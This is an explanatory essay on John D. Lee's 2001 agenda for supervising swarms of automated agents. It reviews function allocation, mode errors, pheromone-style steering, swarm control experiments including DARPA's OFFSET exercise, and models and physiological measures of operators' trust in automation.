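# John D. Lee's 2001 paper on supervising swarms of automated agents

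## Why Lee thought supervising hundreds of agents is a different job

Many people who work with automation no longer operate machines by hand but set goals for them, watch them, and step in when something goes wrong. Researchers in cognitive ergonomics study how well tools and systems fit human perception, memory and decision making. By the end of the twentieth century they knew a good deal about supervising automation in cockpits, on ships and in control rooms, where a small crew watches a few machines. In 2001 the engineer John D. Lee asked what would change if one person had to supervise a swarm of robots or programs, perhaps hundreds of them, that coordinate by reacting to each other and to their surroundings, with no central controller.

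Lee was then an associate professor of industrial engineering at the University of Iowa. His earlier experiments with Neville Moray had linked people's trust in an automatic system to their readiness to let it do the work. In *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics*, Lee set out a research agenda and reported no experiment of his own. Drawing on studies of pilots, ships' crews, insect colonies and patients with brain injuries, he argued that his field needed new ways to monitor and control swarms, methods of analysis that follow behaviour over time, and new constructs, especially trust, to explain when people rely on automation. He called the supervision of swarms "an unresolved issue" and qualified most of his predictions about it with "may" or "could".

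### Dividing the work between people and machines

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described it as two loops. In the inner loop, a computer controls a physical process and receives measurements from it. In the outer loop, a person gives the computer commands and reads its displays. The person has six jobs: plan, give the commands, monitor how the computer carries them out, discover when a task has failed or finished, intervene in emergencies, and learn from experience.

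Lee's problem differs from Sheridan's because agents in a swarm take many of their cues from one another. Sheridan already had in mind a single station that coordinates many automatic subsystems, so large numbers alone do not make Lee's problem new. He compared those subsystems to "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots", each taking its orders from above.

Sheridan admitted in *Automation* that even with a list of the supervisor's jobs, it is still hard to work out the proper human role in each setting. This problem of dividing work between people and automation is usually called function allocation, and the classic answer came from air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) compared what people and machines do well. In their view, people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising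 patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgment. The machines of the day were better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, brief storage of information, computation and doing many things at once. A designer who follows their comparison gives each function to whichever performs it better, and the division then stays fixed.

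Fitts and colleagues qualified the list because nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build. They also warned that people who must watch for long periods with little to do become bored and inattentive, and that an operator who has lost track of the traffic cannot make good decisions in an emergency. They suggested that machines should generally monitor people, but in supervisory control people monitor machines.

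A fixed division also fits badly with work that changes by the minute. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, showed this with the tasks of steering an airliner sideways along its route and managing its climb and descent. Pilots usually do both at takeoff. During the climb they may keep the steering and leave the vertical path to the automation, in cruise they often hand over both, and before landing they may take one back. A designer who had to fix the division for the whole flight would have four options (the pilots do both, the automation does both, or each does one), and none of them is practical. With dynamic function allocation, the division shifts during operation. An exchange in Hancock and Scallen (1997), *Triggering Dynamic Function Allocation*, was about whether the person or the machine triggers the shift.

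Fixed and dynamic allocation both assume that someone, either a designer in advance or an operator at handover, can say what the automation is able to do. Lee doubted this would hold for swarms, whose abilities may develop as the agents adapt to their surroundings. He therefore proposed a third kind, emergent function allocation, in which the division of work develops as the person and the agents adapt to a changing environment.

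One of Lee's examples is a large group of small robots that search for mineral deposits using rules borrowed from foraging ants or honeybees. Suppose an operator sends out two hundred of them, planning to choose promising areas from camera images while the robots take samples. A few robots find a rich deposit, others follow, and soon the group is finding good areas faster than the operator can. The operator switches to checking the ground that the robots have abandoned. If the terrain changes and the robots scatter, the operator may have to choose the areas again. No designer planned this division of work, and it changes without an order from the operator.

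De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defended the old list because it captures the main regularity of automation: people automate what machines do better. They argued that more detailed schemes tend to lose generality and that researchers have tested many of them only in laboratories. Lee's third kind is weaker still by that standard, since he offered no test of it. But his point survives the objection, because the list's comparison requires knowing what the machine can do, and people may not know that about an adapting swarm.

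### From separate devices to a swarm

Lee sorted supervision into three situations. In the simplest, which he thought typical of many systems in 2001, an operator has a few devices that haven't been joined into one system. The operator asks a device for a specific behaviour and gets a predictable response. The operator has to watch each device's output and, above all, the gaps between devices, because information crosses them only if the operator carries it. The typical mistake is failing to pass information from one device to another, which makes the combined result wrong even though each device does what it should.

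In the next situation, the operator supervises several loosely coupled devices that change modes. A mode is the set of rules a device is currently running under, and it can change because of the operator's choice, another device's actions or outside conditions. The operator can choose modes, delegate functions and take them back, but must also keep checking that the devices' joint behaviour is productive. The typical failure is the mode error, which Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, defined as an action that suits one mode of a device while the device is in another.

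They illustrated it with an airliner crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which is normally harmless. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier, and the flight system had already switched to a phase in which selecting a lower altitude starts a mode called open descent. In that mode the engines go to idle, the system holds speed by adjusting pitch, and preprogrammed altitude limits no longer apply. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

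Sarter and Woods found similar confusion when they had twenty airline pilots, each supervising a single aircraft, fly a simulated mission that included an aborted takeoff. Thirteen did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them was following standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. Some pilots could describe the settings afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

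Lee's last situation is the swarm, which he thought changed the kind of work as well as the amount. Many interacting agents can produce emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that is hard to predict from how single agents behave. Lee gave the example of a honeybee colony, which shifts its foraging among many food sources over great distances without depending on how any one bee performs. A swarm's supervisor has to manage the whole group while also monitoring individual agents, and the typical error is to watch one level when the other needs attention. Some of the supervisor's control is indirect, through settings for the entire group, such as how strongly success attracts more agents and how much agents vary their behaviour at random.

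Lee studied this problem because he thought swarms would be useful. A group of simple robots might do some jobs more reliably than one or two large ones, while using less power and weighing less, and it could adapt to changes in its surroundings. His physical examples were planetary exploration and landmine clearance.

He gave more space to software agents that search large bodies of data. He noted that people searching such collections miss important documents, disregard evidence that doesn't fit their first assumptions, and overlook newer data that should change their minds. He faulted both main search tools of the time. Keyword search matches words without reliably capturing their meaning, and a ready-made directory such as Yahoo's reflects one perspective, which may not be the user's. A swarm of programs might instead forage for information and work with the user to organise it in a way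 that suits the user's goals. Lee added that designers did not yet know how to help a person manage those programs.

### Why familiar methods might fall short

Lee began his case for new methods by noting that studies had covered people controlling 2 to 10 agents, while he expected hundreds. He gave no source for the 2 to 10 range and named no number at which the job changes, so the count alone cannot support his argument. The interactions between agents matter more to his argument. Among 10 agents there are 45 pairs that could affect each other, and among 300 there are 44,850. In a swarm only neighbours may interact directly, but the effects can still spread from one neighbourhood to the next. If the agents worked independently, supervising 300 would be a very long version of a familiar job. Two decades later, Miller, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Human Factors Issues and Challenges In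 Research on 'Many-Agent' Control Applications*, still called human control of many agents novel and understudied, especially in real-world research with 50 or more.

Interaction between agents also makes knowing how each one works less useful for predicting what they will do. A pilot who understands an autopilot better can generally predict it better, but an operator who knows every rule in one robot's program may still be surprised by what three hundred copies of it do together. Lee explained that the group's behaviour "is not an intuitive extension of individual agents' behaviour", and he regarded this as the fundamental challenge.

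The operator must therefore divide attention between individual agents and the group, and a problem at one level may not be visible from the other. In the mineral search, every robot might report that it is working while the group has crowded onto one deposit and left most of the terrain unexplored. Or a map of the group might look normal while a few robots with faulty sensors send back worthless samples. Lee thought people might focus on single agents and neglect the group.

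He later favoured feedback about the group more strongly. In the handbook chapter *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt judged such feedback more useful to operators of a swarm than feedback about individual agents. A group display would demand less attention, but it would also make the faulty sensors harder to spot. Neither text reports an experiment comparing the two kinds of display.

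Lee's remaining reason was that emergent behaviour may worsen three known causes of mode errors in existing automation: indirect mode changes, inadequate feedback and inconsistent behaviour. He did not explain how, but the cockpit and ship cases suggest how it might worsen each one.

- **Indirect changes.** At Bangalore a change of mode followed from an action that the pilot had taken for another purpose. In a swarm the whole group may change course because agents have reacted to each other, with no action by the operator at all.
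- **Inadequate feedback.** The cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its satellite positioning signal, and its navigation system fell back on estimates from speed and heading. Lee and Seppelt describe how the crew followed a convincing electronic chart for more than 24 hours without noticing, until the ship ran aground. Hundreds of normal status reports could be just as convincing while the swarm as a whole drifts off its task.
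- **Inconsistent behaviour.** Random variation is part of how a swarm finds new solutions, so the same instruction may lead to different results on different days.

Lee argues here by analogy, using evidence from aircraft and ships, whose modes are distinct states that a designer has defined and can put on a display. A swarm may slide gradually from one pattern of behaviour into another, and people may not misjudge a gradual change in the same way as a sudden switch. The difference does make the usual remedies harder to apply. Sarter and Woods recommended fewer and simpler modes, and displays that show what the automation is doing and will do next. But designers cannot remove a pattern they did not put in, and a display can show what a swarm will do next only if its behaviour can be predicted.

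Lee wrote that emergent behaviour could still be very useful if people design and manage it properly, and he did not rule out human supervision of swarms. But he said researchers would first have to find out what displays operators need, which controls work, and what range of swarm behaviour a person can understand and control.

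## Two ways for one person to control hundreds of robots

Lee thought operators might steer a swarm partly by adjusting two settings for the whole group: positive feedback, which draws more agents to whatever many are already doing, and random variation. Other engineers have kept closer to ordinary command, with a person ordering a task, such as searching a building, and software deciding which robots will do it.

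### Steering by feedback and randomness

Lee took his model from foraging ants. An ant that finds food leaves a chemical called pheromone as it walks back to the nest. Other ants tend to follow the trail, reach the food and add their own pheromone, which strengthens the trail and attracts more ants. Biologists call this stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Robots could do the same by leaving marks on a shared digital map.

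Lee pointed out that a colony pays for a quick trail with a less thorough search. The standard rule for how ants choose between two paths shows why. It goes back to Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*. If A and B are the amounts of pheromone on the two paths, the chance that the next ant takes path A is:

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

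The exponent n sets how sharply ants favour the stronger trail, and therefore how strong the positive feedback is. The number k sets how much pheromone it takes to influence their choice. When k is large compared with A and B, ants choose almost at random.

Suppose two hundred robots search for minerals by this rule, with k = 20. They have left 30 units of marks on the way to one deposit and 10 on the way to another. With n = 2, the chance of taking the stronger trail is 50² / (50² + 30²), or about 0.74. With n = 4 it is about 0.89. Both chances rise as the marks build up:

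| Marks on A and B | n | Chance of taking A | Robots out of 200 that still try B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 | 2 | 0.74 | 53 |
| 30 and 10 | 4 | 0.89 | 23 |
| 100 and 20 | 2 | 0.90 | 20 |
| 100 and 20 | 4 | 0.99 | 2 |

If the first few robots found the poorer deposit, the group with n = 4 soon has only a couple of robots left that could discover the better one, while the group with n = 2 still has about twenty. But if the stronger trail does lead to the better deposit, the effort of those twenty robots is wasted. An operator might therefore start with weak feedback and strengthen it once the robots have covered the terrain. Raising k also keeps the search broad. With k = 100, n = 2 and the original marks, the chance of taking A is only 0.58.

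With this kind of control, changing one number takes no more work for two thousand robots than for two hundred. The operator also doesn't need to know where any particular robot is, and the group can lose a few robots without much harm. Lee and Seppelt returned to the idea in 2009 and called it "hortatory control", a term from earlier research for indirect influence over a system that keeps much of its autonomy. They listed three settings: how far agents follow successful agents, how far they follow the traces the group has left, and how much their paths vary at random.

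The settings may be harder to separate in practice. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) found that ants turn in proportion to the difference in pheromone between their left and right sides, divided by the total pheromone on both sides. The team then showed mathematically that this mild response, combined with random error in the ants' direction, produces a sharp choice curve like that of Deneubourg and colleagues. If robots worked the same way, an operator who changed the randomness would also change how strongly the group favours a trail.

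### Experiments with steering

An operator who dislikes the result of a new setting may not be able to undo it by turning the setting back. Brown, Kerman and Goodrich (2014), in *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, simulated 100 agents that avoid close neighbours, line up with neighbours somewhat further away, and move towards any others they can sense. Such a group settles into either a flock that travels in one direction or a ring that rotates around a centre. Both patterns are attractors, which are states that a changing system tends to move towards and stay in.

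When Brown and his co-authors widened the zone within which agents line up, the ring became a flock. The flock persisted as the researchers narrowed the zone again, and broke up only when the zone had shrunk to nothing. The agents then circled in both directions instead of forming the original ring.

They also objected to global settings on principle, because an operator who broadcasts to every agent becomes a central controller, and the swarm loses some of its robustness. They therefore ran simulations, without real people or robots, in which an operator influenced only some of the agents while the rest reacted to their neighbours. They varied the number of influenced agents from 10 to 100 and the weight of the operator's commands from 0.1 to 1, with ten runs for each combination.

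With enough influenced agents, the operator could switch the group between a flock and a ring. Pulling agents towards a point turned flocks into rings, but too much control could prevent this. When the operator pulled most of the agents with full weight, they often circled the point in a bunch without spreading into a ring, and became a flock again once the operator stopped pulling. Turning the agents' headings worked better for changing rings into flocks, because flocks made by pulling usually became rings again afterwards.

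Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013), in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, found a similar limit in a search task. The swarm could either spread out automatically or go to points the user chose. Some human influence helped when there were many obstacles and narrow passages, but beyond a certain point, more influence made the swarm perform worse. This may be because a swarm needs time to settle after a command, and a new command can interrupt it before it has settled.

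To steer a group, the operator also has to know what it is doing. In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016) proposed that people naturally perceive a swarm through its collective state, such as a flock or a ring, and can manage it at that level. They asked 33 people to steer four simulated flocks in the same session, with only one flock on screen at a time. Each flock had a target heading that drifted, and it counted as under control if it stayed within five degrees of the target for at least half the scored time.

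In the easiest condition, participants saw 20 agents in each flock and could influence 70. They controlled an average of 2.93 flocks, where the researchers had predicted 4. In the hardest condition, they saw 2 agents, could influence 40, and had targets that drifted faster. They controlled an average of 0.51 flocks, against a prediction of 1. In the two intermediate conditions, they averaged 1.72 and 1.48 flocks, against predictions of 2.

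With about 100 agents per flock, the best of these results amounts to one person keeping nearly 300 simulated agents on course. This supports Lee's idea that people can manage a group without managing its members. It is weaker evidence about perception, because the screen showed a line marking the computer's estimate of each flock's heading, and a participant could follow the line without making sense of the agents. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they had never directly measured how people perceive a swarm. They did show that a simple statistical program could tell flocks from rings by watching a few agents for long enough, so the necessary information is available in the agents' movements, though people may not use it.

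The largest comparison of control methods among these experiments was less favourable to indirect steering. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, recruited 32 people at the University of Pittsburgh to control between 50 and 200 simulated robots. In each five-minute mission, the robots had to collect information from objects that appeared at random. Some participants drew a box around a group of robots and gave it an order. Others placed beacons that changed the behaviour of any robot nearby. Beacons resemble stigmergy because the operator changes the environment and the robots react to it.

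With 100 robots, people who selected groups scored 779 on average and people who used beacons scored 627. A simple program with no operator scored 847. Its robots wandered at random, moved towards any object they sensed and stayed until they had collected everything.

The program's lead came from the open map, where it collected 68% of the available information, compared with 49% for people who selected groups. On a map of rooms and corridors, the program collected 30% and these people collected 35%. People adapted better to obstacles than this program did, but two more advanced programs, whose robots spread out by keeping away from obstacles and each other, beat the average participant on every map.

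Kolling and colleagues wrote the programs for this exact task, but gave the human operators only general behaviours such as gathering, spreading out or moving to a point. A real mission may change in ways that no programmer foresaw. Practice could also matter. One experienced operator, who had helped design the interface, collected 60% in a single run on the map of rooms and corridors, more than any of the programs averaged there.

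The study also bears on whether numbers alone make the job harder. Kolling and colleagues gave the robots in larger swarms weaker sensors, so that every swarm had about the same total capability. The programs did about equally well at every swarm size. Human scores fell by roughly 80 points for every 100 extra robots with group selection, and by nearly 150 with beacons. So Lee was right to worry about numbers, but scores fell faster with the more indirect method. His own proposal, adjusting a swarm's parameters, might do better or worse than beacons. Kolling and colleagues classed it as a separate kind of control, arguably the most indirect, and did not test it.

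### Commanding through ready-made tactics

One argument for direct command is that operators usually know which tasks they want done, such as searching a particular building or watching a particular street, but have no obvious way to turn that knowledge into a value of n. If software can choose suitable robots and the robots can find their own way, the operator gives one order per task, however many robots the task needs. The operator can also predict the result more easily and can still give an order to a single robot.

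The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested this approach in the field in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answered "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They reported on their own team's part in the final exercise, held in November 2021 at an army training site built like a small town. Ground robots and small drones had to gather information, find a target and deal with hazards. Printed tags represented people, clues and bombs, and some tags carried radio devices that could disable a robot.

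The commander wore a virtual reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. To have a building searched, the commander chose a ready-made tactic, and a central program called the dispatcher could pick nearby robots with the right cameras. The team also prepared mission plans that launched many tactics at a signal. The display gave robots on the same task the same colour, and the commander could point at one robot to see its battery level and current job. The display therefore showed both the group and the individual robots, the two levels Lee expected operators to divide their attention between.

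On 16 November, one commander had 91 real vehicles ready and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, up to 30 of them simulated. They may not all have been active at once, because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. In the last shift, the team had 190 real and simulated vehicles available and deployed 110, but two commanders shared the work.

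The "single human" also had help from other team members, who changed batteries, watched for safety and told the commander which plans and tactics to issue. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had been on the project since 2017, so their performance is weak evidence of what a newly trained operator could do.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted 60 or more as overload. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone picked up speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks turned these measurements into estimates of mental, physical, hearing and speech workload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for visual workload the team used average values from a model of a person supervising one uncrewed aircraft. The noise meter failed during every shift, and they replaced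 its missing readings with random values around the average.

Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, which matches dividing 377 by the 11,804 estimates in the normal range rather than by the total. Yet they write in their abstract that the commanders' workload "frequently" crossed the overload threshold.

Both descriptions fit the data, because overload was rare over the whole exercise but came in bursts and occurred in eight of the twelve shifts with data. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, 16% of the estimates showed overload. The longest unbroken stretch came the next day and lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. An average over many hours doesn't show these bursts, which are when a supervisor is most likely to be needed.

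The estimates could also be too high or too low. Stress seems to have raised the physical workload figures, and the estimates averaged 47, while the commanders' own ratings averaged 33. But commanders watching a crowded virtual town may have had more visual work than a model built around one aircraft would estimate. Adams and colleagues had no comparison group using a different interface or method of control, so it's impossible to tell from the figures how much the tactics and the dispatcher reduced the load.

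One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose vehicles. In one such shift, it would assign both real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the launch area. At other times, the position data lagged by half a minute or more, and the commander described "flying blind". Direct command kept the number of robots manageable as long as the software between the commander and the robots worked, but when it failed, the commander had to handle robots one at a time.

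OFFSET therefore largely answers the worry about numbers, but it hardly tests Lee's harder problem. The robots planned their own routes and sometimes coordinated with each other to avoid collisions, but their tasks came from a commander, a prepared plan or a central dispatcher, much as in the supervisory control that Sheridan described in 1984. Nobody had to manage a group whose abilities developed through local interaction or whose division of work emerged along the way. The steering experiments of 2013 to 2016 come closer, but they used only simulated agents whose rules and basic behaviours the researchers already knew.

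The better approach for a job probably depends on whether someone can name the tasks in advance and whether the robots can stay in touch with a central system. The mock town mostly met both conditions. But on 17 November the radio network kept failing, and for most of the first ninety minutes the team could get almost no real vehicles into the air. Robots that coordinate locally might have continued the search, although an operator without a radio link could not have steered them either. On a distant planet, one of Lee's examples, long signal delays would make it hard to send a new order whenever something changed, so a swarm that needs only occasional adjustment would be more attractive. None of these studies compared the two kinds of control with the same robots and the same mission, so they don't show how much predictability an operator would give up for a swarm's independence.

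## Trust in many agents, and how to measure it over time

The more independence an operator gives a swarm, the harder it is to predict exactly what the swarm will do next. Lee thought trust would then partly determine when people leave the agents alone, when they intervene, and whether they watch the group or its members. He based this on experiments and field studies, none involving swarms, in which trust affected whether people used ordinary automation or did the work by hand.

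### Why people fall back on trust

Three years later, in *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They argued that trust guides reliance, which is a behavior, when automation is too complex to understand completely and no procedure covers the situation.

Both conditions could easily apply to a swarm. If two hundred mineral-hunting robots abandon a promising area, the operator can't trace every interaction that led them away before deciding whether to send them back, so he or she has to judge whether such moves usually turn out well.

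That judgment can lead to misuse (relying on automation too much) or disuse (relying on it too little). Lee and See give the example of pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do.

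Trust can be right on average but change too little as a system's ability changes, which Lee and See call poor resolution. For example, if a swarm's ability varies between 2 and 9 out of 10 with the terrain while the operator's trust stays between 5 and 6, the operator trusts the swarm too much on difficult ground and too little on easy ground. Lee and See also ask whether trust follows changes in ability from moment to moment, and whether a person trusts different parts of a system to different degrees.

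People may base their trust on how well automation performs, how it works, or what its designers built it to do. Knowing how it works helps less with a swarm, because the rules each agent follows may not reveal what the group will do. The operator then has to rely more on performance, and Lee and See warn that trust based on only one of the three can be volatile.

But trust may not predict well who will rely on a machine. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the research in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was, on average, quite low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Earlier experiments on automation had given contradictory answers about whether trust links reliability to reliance, so Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass set out to test this for swarms in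 *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*.

Self-confidence may explain some of the weak correlation between trust and use of the automation. An operator who rates the automation 8 out of 10 and their own skill 9 may work by hand, while one who rates the automation 5 and their own skill 3 may hand over the job. Trust could still help explain why either operator later switches.

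### Averages, trajectories and attractors

Lee argued that researchers needed better ways to study changes in trust over time. Suppose a swarm works well for five missions and badly for the next five. One operator relies on it for the five good missions and then takes over for the bad ones. Another distrusts it at first, comes to trust it after the five good missions, and relies on it for the five bad ones. Both rely on the swarm half the time, but only the first does so when it works well.

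The usual method, analysis of variance, tests whether averages differ across experimental conditions by more than chance would explain. It can show whether a new display increases reliance overall, but these two operators would look identical if a researcher averaged all ten missions. Lee's complaint is partly about how people use the method, since the researcher could compare the first five missions with the last five. But that comparison still wouldn't show how the result of one mission affects the next decision.

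Time series analysis keeps the observations in order and estimates how much each one depends on those before it. It could show that the second operator's reliance lags the swarm's ability by five missions. However, an equation for the typical path may not show that similar operators in similar circumstances can end up doing opposite things.

Lee suggested mapping attractors as valleys in a landscape. Each position in the landscape represents a state of the operator and automation together, such as the share of time the operator relies on the swarm. The deeper the valley, the larger the disturbance needed to leave it. If there is one valley at full reliance and another at none, a small early failure might determine where an operator settles. The valleys can also become deeper or shallower over time.

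Such a map shows which outcomes are likely and how stable they are, but not why a particular operator reached one of them. Making one also takes many more observations than tracing a single path. Lee noted that researchers had used this approach successfully to study the control of movement but had only begun to apply it to thinking and social behaviour. He did not say which variable to measure for a swarm.

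Later data on reliance suggest two separate states. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, used results from 24 people who ran a simulated juice plant in four-minute trials. Within a trial, people tended to use automatic control either all the time or not at all. If half used it all the time and half never used it, the average would be 50%, which would not match any individual's use.

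### What the juice plant experiments showed

Lee's evidence for time series analysis came from an earlier version of this task. In his 1992 dissertation under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee reported four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could use three automatic controllers or work by hand, and rated both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own control. A fault's effect on trust was spread over several trials.

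Lee and Moray described this with an equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give as:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust in trial t, P is the plant's performance, F is the occurrence of a fault, and a is random variation. A₁ and A₂ are the weights on performance and faults, and the φ terms set the influence of the previous trial.

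The first term gives trust inertia. If a fault lowers trust by 4 points, 80% of the effect carries over to each new trial, and nothing else changes, trust is still down 3.2 points after one trial, 2.6 after two and 2.0 after three. Gao and Lee cite a carryover value of 0.5 from an earlier study with similar tasks. At that value, the drop would shrink to 0.5 points after three trials.

Lee and Moray's 1994 model predicts reliance instead of trust. Gao and Lee describe its ingredients in words, and they can be written in this form:

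U(t) = φU(t−1) + w[T(t) − C(t)] + b + e(t)

U is the use of automatic control, T is trust, C is self-confidence, b is the operator's individual bias for or against automation, and e is random variation. φ sets the weight of earlier use, and w sets the weight of the gap between trust and self-confidence.

In the dissertation, the model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the automatic controllers. Another experiment with different faults gave the model similar support. But these figures don't measure how much trust contributes, because someone who generally likes automation and used it last time will probably use it again, even if their trust has changed a little.

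The equation for trust would also be hard to apply to a swarm. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that it relies on measures of performance and faults that may fit only the original experiment. A broken pump is easy to record as a fault, but it's much less clear when a fault begins if a swarm gradually crowds onto one deposit.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that failures lowered trust more than successes raised it, in line with Lee and Moray's results. It also argues that trust and self-confidence probably affect each other, so treating them as independent influences may be too simple.

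In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), Guo and Yang model the different effects of success and failure on trust. Their model keeps a running score for successes, α, and another for failures, β, and predicts trust as α / (α + β). Suppose the scores are 8 and 2, a success adds 1 to α, and a failure adds 3 to β. A success would raise trust from 0.80 to 0.82, while a failure would lower it to 0.62. For an experienced operator with scores of 80 and 20, the same failure would lower trust only to 0.78.

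This model predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's equation when Guo and Yang compared them. However, it assumes that the automation's ability stays constant, and Lee expected that a swarm's would not. If a swarm changes after hundreds of successful missions, an operator whose trust has settled in this way may take a long time to notice.

Reliance may also change slowly because people are reluctant to switch. In Gao and Lee's model, operators stay with automatic control until their self-confidence exceeds their trust by a set threshold, and return to it only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same amount. Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore behave differently if one was already using automatic control and the other manual. The behavior of Brown and colleagues' simulated flocks similarly depended on their history.

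The model explained 74% to 79% of the variance in four experimental conditions, although Gao and Lee chose some of its settings by fitting them to the same data. In one condition, removing the inertia of trust and self-confidence reduced the variance explained from 79% to 77%, while removing the threshold reduced it to 6%. Even without this inertia, the simulated operators updated their beliefs about the plant gradually, so the results don't rule out slow learning. But they suggest that repairing an operator's trust may not be enough to change what the operator does.

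### Could sweat reveal misplaced trust?

Lee's boldest suggestion was to measure the calibration of trust by skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal activates the sweat glands. He took the idea from a gambling task in which players draw cards from several decks, some of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara and colleagues (1997) found that healthy players had a skin response before choosing from a risky deck, even before they recognised the deck as risky. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex lacked this response. Lee predicted that well-calibrated operators would have a similar response when relying on automation became risky, and that poorly calibrated operators would not.

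Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. Bechara and colleagues replied that emotion can help people decide even when they know the risks, and that some patients chose badly despite knowing which decks were bad. If they are right, emotion still matters, but there is less reason to hope that a skin sensor could detect a risk before the operator is aware of it.

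Card players also learn about each deck by drawing from it repeatedly, but a swarm may become risky in a way that its operator has never experienced. A calm operator could be trusting an unreliable swarm, so a researcher has to know how reliable the swarm is at that moment to judge whether the trust is justified. Researchers can know this in a laboratory, but a control system that had this information could simply show it to the operator.

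Later studies have mostly tried to detect how much people trust a machine, which is easier than detecting whether that trust is justified. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* links lower skin conductance to higher trust. *Persona-PhysioSync AV* summarises a driving study by Mühl and colleagues (2020) in which people trusted human drivers more than autonomous ones, and their skin conductance was consistent with their ratings.

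Other researchers have combined skin response with brain waves. *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (2018) used data from 45 people to develop sensors that estimate trust in real time. Hu and colleagues had earlier used ten features of the two signals to separate trust from distrust. *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020) calls that result promising but says the same features probably won't work for everyone, because important brain-wave features vary between people.

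Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, are more sceptical about skin response. It also rises with stress, workload and pleasant excitement, so a busy operator could look like a distrustful one. They advise against using it as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated it further, and doubt that it will ever correlate more than moderately with trust.

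### The swarm or its members?

Lee left open how people could calibrate their trust in both the individual agents and the group. Research on organisations suggests asking people about their trust in each separately. Lee and See describe evidence that employees base their trust in a supervisor on the supervisor's ability, integrity and goodwill, but base their trust in an organisation on its support and fairness.

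People may nevertheless let the failure of individual robots affect their view of the whole swarm. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, using system-wide trust theory, which holds that people tend to treat linked machines as one system, so a failure in one can lower trust in the rest. People were less willing to rely on the swarm as more of its robots degraded, controlling for how well it found its targets.

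Whether those people were making a mistake depends on what they were judging. If 20 of 200 robots fail and the rest collect as many samples as the full swarm did, the swarm is as useful as before, and one of the reasons for building a swarm is that it can keep working despite such losses. But it now has fewer robots to spare, so an operator who trusts it less for the next, longer mission may be well calibrated.

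Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, found that people tended to base decisions on a swarm's physical characteristics because they couldn't clearly perceive its performance. Operators might then trust a swarm because it looks orderly, even if it is searching the wrong place, or interfere with a messy one that is searching well.

Better information could help, though a good record alone may make people less careful. When 32 people performed swarm tasks under different levels of reliability and transparency, trust based on either one correlated with more reliance and faster responses. But trust based on reliability correlated with fewer correct rejections, while trust based on transparency correlated with more. These correlations don't prove that either kind of trust caused the difference, but they suggest that designers should ask why operators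 trust a swarm as well as how much.

### Lee's later work

Lee has since questioned how much calibration can explain. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argued that increasingly capable automation and flatter workplace hierarchies call for a different view of trust. They criticised research that focuses on adjusting a person's trust to produce the right amount of reliance, and paid more attention to how people and automation respond to each other.

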